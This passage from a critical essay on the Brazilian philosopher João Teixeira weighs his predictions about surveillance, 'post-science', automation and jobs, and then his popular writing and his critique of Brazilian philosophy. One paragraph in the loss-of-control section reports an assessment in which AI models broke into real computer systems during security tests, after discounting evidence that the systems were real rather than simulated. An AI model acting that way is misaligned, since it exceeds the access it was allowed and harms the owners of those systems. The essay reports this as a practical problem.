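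He then gave a bleaker reason, that taking sides no longer makes any difference because technology has already run us over. This weakens his point about researchers. If they can think ahead about what they are building, they can also decide not to build it, and then it matters a good deal what they and the public support. He also retreated from his 2015 call for democratic debate. He could have declined to judge technology as a whole without this fatalism, and in practice he judges particular technologies throughout the book.

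### "Digital totalitarianism"

Teixeira uses the phrase "digital totalitarianism" for a society in which governments and a few companies hold everyone's personal data. He imagines software that combines what people say about themselves online with the traces they leave unintentionally. This would reveal more about people than they know about themselves, and the software could offer each person the right product or candidate at the right moment. He considers the situation irreversible, partly because nobody can easily opt out. He notes that even parking on some streets in São Paulo requires a smartphone.

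His main example is Estonia, where every citizen has an electronic identity card for public services. Only the state and the cardholder can see the data, and the system notifies cardholders when someone changes their records. Teixeira admired the project but worried about who would oversee the state. A government might one day punish offenders by cancelling their cards, which would cut them off from services such as health care.

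That fear is precise and reasonable, but the word "totalitarianism" is less precise, because it groups companies that want to sell products with states that can imprison their critics. Teixeira also underestimated the law. He predicted that European rules on data could never be strict, because governments needed good relations with the social networks. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which began to apply in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under it. The regulation has not ended the collection of personal data, but it shows that governments can still act.

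### Post-science

Teixeira's boldest claim is that science has given way to "post-science", which explores stored data instead of the world. He starts from a crisis in physics. String theory, which tries to unite quantum mechanics with general relativity, requires dimensions that no existing instrument can detect, so physicists cannot test it. Computers, however, can now find patterns in enormous collections of data. Teixeira takes up Chris Anderson's argument in *Wired* magazine that such methods make scientific theories unnecessary. He concludes that there are no more scientific discoveries and no new theories.

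Unlike Anderson, he regrets this. Theories let people understand nature, and a world of correlations that nobody can explain might seem as magical as one full of spirits. He also predicted that computers would do most scientific research within decades, and that scientists would begin to lose their jobs.

The claim that discovery had ended was already false in 2018. In 2015, physicists had detected gravitational waves for the first time, using new instruments. String theory's problems affect one branch of physics and do not show that the experimental method has failed elsewhere.

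AI's mathematical results of 2026 also count against him. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of finding approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof invents a completely new construction. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a November proof of exactly how the work of multiplying two very large tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Both results are discoveries that rest on a chain of reasoning, whereas post-science was supposed to offer only correlations. They leave open whether AI will produce new theories of nature, which were Teixeira's main concern.

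His prediction about scientists' jobs has held up better. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About 70% said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. His question about understanding also remains, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands why.

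### Why he expected no full automation

Teixeira distinguishes digitisation from automation, and counts a task as automatic only when people no longer have to take part in it. He illustrates the difference with a sick person's trip to hospital. The patient orders a taxi on a phone, the driver types in the address, a receptionist and a doctor enter data, and at the pharmacy a barcode fails and a supervisor has to come. Every step involves a computer but still requires human work. He thought several obstacles would keep most work in this half-automated state.

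Teixeira first discusses technological failure. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Teixeira infers that programmers can find out whether an algorithm works only by testing it. He cites a European rocket that exploded in 1996 because of a programming error, and a Soviet Mars probe that shut itself down in 1988 because a few hyphens were missing from its code. Safeguards add more technology, which can also fail. Some programs now evolve by trial and selection and may work well even though no human can read them, so he asks who will repair them.

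Teixeira's examples are stronger than his argument that failures are unavoidable. Turing's result rules out a single method for checking all programs, but programmers can still prove that a particular program is correct. Teixeira mentions seL4 as a tool that checks software for defects, but it is the core of an operating system, and its developers proved mathematically that its code does what its specification says. Such proofs are expensive and do not cover a faulty specification or broken hardware, so failures will continue, but more of them can be prevented than he suggests.

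Energy is another obstacle. Teixeira says that Google alone uses as much electricity as a city of 200,000 people, and that a solar cell cannot produce enough power to move the robot that carries it. Robots also need plastic, which comes from oil. He concludes that connecting every object to the internet will be viable only if it saves enough energy to make up for the damage. This is a sound test for any new technology, but a technology that fails it now could pass later if it used less energy or did less damage.

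He also expected cyberattacks to increase as people connect more devices. An attacker could shut down a power grid, take over a car or, as one group claimed to have done in 2008, switch off a pacemaker. This warning is reasonable, but Teixeira also writes, without offering evidence, that the attacks of 11 September 2001 could hardly have happened without hackers and that antivirus companies probably pay people to spread viruses.

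Teixeira also thought existing industries would resist change. Oil companies, repair shops, insurers and millions of drivers depend on the car, and investors do not want to lose what they have spent. Where wages are very low, employers may find it cheaper to make people work like robots than to buy robots.

By late 2026 the evidence partly supports him. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt (2026) in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Driverless taxis, which he expected to spread slowly and unevenly, now operate routinely in some American cities. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. But California barred the company's cars from freeways in November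 after several drove into a construction closure.

### Half the workforce

Teixeira expected work to break up into short, badly paid jobs found through apps such as Uber, rather than disappear. Yet in the same passage he wrote that in the coming years half of those able to work would never have an occupation in their lives. He cited a 2013 Oxford Martin School study, according to which 50% of jobs could be automated within twenty years, and called this figure a world average that also applied to Brazil.

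*The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimates that 47% of jobs in the United States are at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not predict how many jobs would actually disappear, or say that the people who held them would never work again.

So far, nothing like the permanent unemployment that Teixeira forecast has happened. The International Labour Organization (2025), in *World Employment and Social Outlook*, put global unemployment at 5%. In call centres, where chatbots compete directly with people, Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This looks more like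 the insecure work that Teixeira described than permanent unemployment, although eight years is too short to test a claim about whole lives.

He accepted the usual remedy, a guaranteed minimum income, only as a stopgap, because he feared that relief from poverty would lead to more births and so to more poverty. Birth rates, however, have generally fallen as countries have become richer. He put more faith in teaching children the logic of programming, which he called one of the main antidotes to unemployment. That advice is now a poor guide to finding a job, because AI writes so much code. His suggestion that work requiring empathy, such as nursing and teaching, would be automated last seems more likely to prove right.

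### Loss of control

Besides unemployment and surveillance, the book discusses climate change, overpopulation, the decline of skills such as finding one's way, and who is responsible when a driverless car kills someone. Teixeira writes that AI is putting human survival at risk because it makes workers superfluous while medicine keeps increasing their number.

Teixeira discusses loss of control over AI in several places, mostly as a problem of repair. He reports that Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, predicted that machines would gradually take over decisions until nobody could switch them off. Teixeira himself warns that a fault spreading through connected devices would resemble a revolt of the machines. He adds that we do not fully control or understand what some programs do, and asks who could fix them after a breakdown.

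These passages do not consider a machine that works well but pursues its task in a way its makers do not want. This is now a practical problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. They had not broken down in Teixeira's sense, so a repairer would have found no fault.

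## Writing and teaching for a wider public

Teixeira told Jorge in 2009 that he had written teaching texts, popular introductions and books that set out his own ideas. *Como ler a filosofia da mente* (2008) was meant as an introduction, but it includes some disputed ideas of his own.

### Philosophy of mind in sixty minutes

The publisher Paulus had invited him to write the first book in a series called "Como ler Filosofia" ("How to Read Philosophy"). On its first page he promises to present the philosophy of mind in sixty minutes without losing precision or seriousness. He wrote for undergraduates in philosophy, psychology, computer science and related subjects. The book cost ten reais, then about five US dollars. *A mente pós-evolutiva*, which another publisher released two years later, cost 24 reais, according to Nöth.

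Teixeira called the format a real challenge. He lightened it with jokes, such as those in the chapter on Descartes, and wrote that materialists are afraid of ghosts. He also included some claims that he expected specialists to notice even if beginners did not. In the chapter on materialism, he suggested that brain imaging had made certain positions of Wittgenstein's untenable. He described this to Jorge as a provocation, without saying which positions he meant.

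One likely candidate is a remark in *Zettel*, a collection of Wittgenstein's notes. He wrote that nothing seemed more natural to him than to suppose that no process in the brain corresponds to thinking, so that nobody could read thoughts off a brain. Brain imaging has made this supposition harder to defend. In 2008, Kendrick Kay and colleagues could usually tell from brain scans which of 120 photographs a person was looking at, although looking at a picture is not the same as thinking.

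Wittgenstein's better-known view is that we learn and apply words for mental states by outward signs such as what people say and do. Brain imaging does not undermine this view, because researchers have to show people something or ask them what they are thinking to find out what a pattern of brain activity goes with. Teixeira came close to saying this in his later book on Kant.

He had earlier used Wittgenstein to criticize psychology in *Psicologia, Ciência Cognitiva e Simulação* (Teixeira, 2000), an essay for the UFSCar magazine *Olhar*. He quoted Wittgenstein's remark that psychology has experimental methods and conceptual confusion, calling it bombastic but largely agreeing with it. He thought psychology had made little progress since Wilhelm Wundt tried to found it as a science in the nineteenth century, and that one school had simply followed another.

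He found the same confusion in research on consciousness. He told Jorge that some scientists use the word for the mind as a whole and others for self-awareness, and that having both "awareness" and "consciousness" in English adds to the confusion. He concluded that people would hardly accept any theory of consciousness as final, because "we do not know exactly what we are talking about". But agreement on a definition often comes after a good theory. Chemists, for example, argued for a long time about what counted as an element until atomic theory settled the question.

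In the interview, Teixeira also explained to non-specialists the dispute among neuroscientists over how far each mental function has its own region of the brain. He compared the opposing view, that all the regions work together, to a *mutirão*, the Brazilian custom of neighbours joining in to finish a job. He thought research had shown that basic functions have specialised areas, but that the question was still open for higher functions.

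He reported that some people expect localised functions to lead to reductionism, since a function with only one brain area is easy to equate with that area. But a function might have its own area without reducing to what the neurons there are doing, and one spread over the whole brain could still be nothing more than the joint activity of all the brain's parts. Teixeira's non-reductive materialism could therefore be true whether or not functions are localised.

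### The website and the free books

In about 2007 Teixeira opened a Portuguese-only website, Filosofia da Mente no Brasil ("Philosophy of Mind in Brazil"). By the time of the interview it had received more than 6,000 visitors, or about eight a day. He took this as a sign of growing interest among students of philosophy, psychology and computer science, though the number is modest even for a specialised subject. It is unclear what became of the site.

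His first book was out of print by then. In 2017 Editora Fi, a publisher in Porto Alegre, brought out the second edition of *O que é inteligência artificial* as a free electronic book, and a year later it did the same with the 190-page *O pesadelo de Descartes*. Editora Fi publishes all its books under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy, translate, adapt or sell them if they credit the author. The same terms cover *O que é filosofia da mente* and Teixeira's 2020 article on folk psychology. A teacher can therefore give any of these texts to a whole class for free, which was not possible even with a book that cost ten reais.

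Teixeira likes to begin with a story. The 1990 introduction opens with a medieval theologian visiting "King Albert the Great". A mechanical doll opens the door and bows like a butler, and the indignant theologian smashes it. Teixeira uses the story to prepare readers for their own reaction to the idea of a thinking machine, and says the story may even be true. Albert the Great was a friar and bishop, not a king, and the theologian in the usual version of the legend is his pupil Thomas Aquinas.

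Teixeira makes other slips of this kind. He writes that nobody has definitely established that Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck existed, but Vaucanson exhibited it in Paris in 1739. An epigraph in *O pesadelo de Descartes* attributes to Albert Einstein a warning that technology will produce a generation of idiots, but there is no good evidence that Einstein said it. These mistakes do not damage Teixeira's arguments, but beginners are the least able to catch them. The open licence lets anyone publish a corrected version.

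His best popular writing shows the same taste for concrete detail. He compares people who announce that human work is no longer needed to people who let off the fireworks before the procession has started. To explain why forecasts of the end of work have failed so far, he lists what happened to older technologies and trades. Electricity put lamplighters out of work but created jobs for electricians. The bicycle survived the car, and windmills came back as wind turbines.

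He is less convincing on education. He blames the attempt to automate the professions largely on the failure of universities, which in his view cannot pass on knowledge as fast as people store it. He compares schools that try to improve their teaching to someone racing an aeroplane. He also says that the twentieth century spent more on education than any other, with the most disappointing results. Yet the share of adults who could read rose from about one in five in 1900 to about four in five by 2000. Employers also have a reason to automate skilled work however well universities teach, because it saves them money.

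### Colleagues and former students

In 2015 the São Paulo publisher FiloCzar published *Filosofia da mente, ciência cognitiva e o pós-humano*, a volume of fifteen chapters for Teixeira's sixtieth birthday. Its editors were Monica Aiub, Mariana Broens and Maria Eunice Quilici Gonzalez. Teixeira and Gonzalez had reviewed Woodfield's book about purpose together in 1983. In a review with the same title as the volume, Machado and Santos Sobrinho (2016) call Teixeira one of Brazil's main authorities on philosophy of mind and cognitive science. They were not neutral, since Machado had earned his doctorate at UFSCar and written one of the chapters.

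Several contributors took up Teixeira's own ideas. Lucia Santaella discussed his expectation that the line between the human and the artificial would soon disappear. Márcia Avelino started from a remark in *Inteligência artificial: uma odisseia da mente* to compare how different countries' laws treat robots, then discussed friendship and love among cyborgs.

Edna Alves de Souza wrote a chapter about Teixeira's proposal of "minimalist physicalism". Materialists usually say that there is nothing mental beyond physical systems, that mental states are brain states, or that matter has some properties that physics cannot explain. According to Machado and Santos Sobrinho's summary of the chapter, Teixeira wanted to drop the assumption behind this debate, that everything must be either material or immaterial. The mind would then be distinct from matter but still a natural phenomenon.

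This proposal has the advantage of keeping the mind within the reach of science without equating it with the brain. But the difficulty then becomes defining "natural". If a thing can be natural without being material, Teixeira needs some other test of what is natural. David Chalmers, for example, whom most people would call a dualist, could accept the proposal as it stands, because he thinks consciousness is not physical but follows laws of nature.

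The last chapter, by Gabriel Mograbi, is the most personal. He describes Teixeira as sceptical that brain measurements could establish what a person is thinking, and as more interested in computer simulation. He recalls a discussion with him at the 2010 national meeting of Brazil's association of graduate programmes in philosophy, and thanks him for debating in an open and democratic way, the quality Teixeira found most lacking in Brazilian philosophy.

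### The quarrel with academic philosophy

Teixeira had told Jorge that Brazilian universities were short-sighted about cognitive science and philosophy of mind. He said many lecturers were out of date, which had led to prejudice against the new subjects. He thought philosophy was the worst case because some of its professors were extremely dogmatic and disliked anything new. He acknowledged that universities everywhere have been short-sighted, but said Brazil's were also too disorganised to run interdisciplinary projects.

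He thought one result was a fashion for treating cognitive science as only neuroscience. He quoted a colleague's joke that Brazil was training neuroscientists who want to pick up thoughts with tweezers. Teixeira gave no figures for any of this. Lack of money may also explain some of the problems with organisation he complained about, since he said Brazil invested far less in these studies than the United States, Canada, China or Europe.

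Teixeira (2021) gave the complaint a historical and political explanation in *Filosofia jabuticaba*, whose subtitle means "Coloniality and Authoritarian Thought in Brazil". The jabuticaba is a Brazilian fruit whose name Brazilians use for oddities that exist only in their country. Teixeira criticises *comentarismo*, the habit of commenting on foreign philosophers instead of doing philosophy. Aiub, who wrote the publisher's description, says this habit makes Brazilians believe they are incapable of philosophy. Teixeira traces the habit to authoritarian ways of thinking that began with colonisation, and he sees the same inheritance in the country's polarised politics. He also holds that the lack of free thought helps preserve a culture of corruption and privilege.

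"Coloniality" is a term from Latin American philosophy. The philosopher Julio Cabrera explains that colonialism as a concrete situation ended during the twentieth century but left behind a "colonial matrix", which includes a low opinion of what non-Europeans can think. Cabrera says that Brazilian philosophers are missing from supposedly universal debates for political rather than strictly philosophical reasons. If he is right, Brazilians could give up *comentarismo* and still receive little attention abroad.

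Teixeira wants Brazilians to find their place in an international "agora", or public square, and to propose subjects for discussion as well as accept other people's, rather than create a purely Brazilian philosophy. That is a sensible aim, but most of his books are in Portuguese, which few philosophers outside the Portuguese-speaking countries can read. He may have had to choose between reaching his students and joining the international discussion.

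There is also a good case for close commentary. French professors helped set up the philosophy course at USP, where Teixeira took his first degree, and many of its teachers later followed the French historian Victor Goldschmidt. In Goldschmidt's method, a reader retraces the order of a philosopher's reasons before judging the conclusions. This guards against refuting claims the philosopher never made. Teixeira's 2021 reply to Searle would have benefited from some of that caution.

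The method does harm when students never get past the first stage. People inside USP worried about this too. In the late 1990s Oswaldo Porchat, who had done much to establish Goldschmidt's approach there, urged USP's students to start philosophising for themselves. So Teixeira's complaint was not new, and a philosopher could share it without accepting his account of where the habit came from.

That account explains only part of this. The idea of coloniality fits well with the prestige of French teachers at a Brazilian university more than a century after independence, but it does not explain why philosophers in France and Germany also write a great deal of commentary on the classics. The connection with corruption is weaker still, because countries with plenty of original philosophy have also had corrupt governments.

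Much of Teixeira's work explains Turing, Searle, Dennett or Kant to Brazilian readers, though he usually also disputes their views. Others have begun to comment on his own work. PhilArchive's *Results for 'Joao Teixeira'* includes a 2023 article by Sâmara Costa in the Brazilian journal *Kalagatos*, which starts from his note on two theories of emotion, those of the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who studied emotions as people experience them, and the neurobiologist António Damásio, who looks for their basis in the body and brain. Costa returns to both men's books and adds a third theory, by the American philosopher Jesse Prinz.
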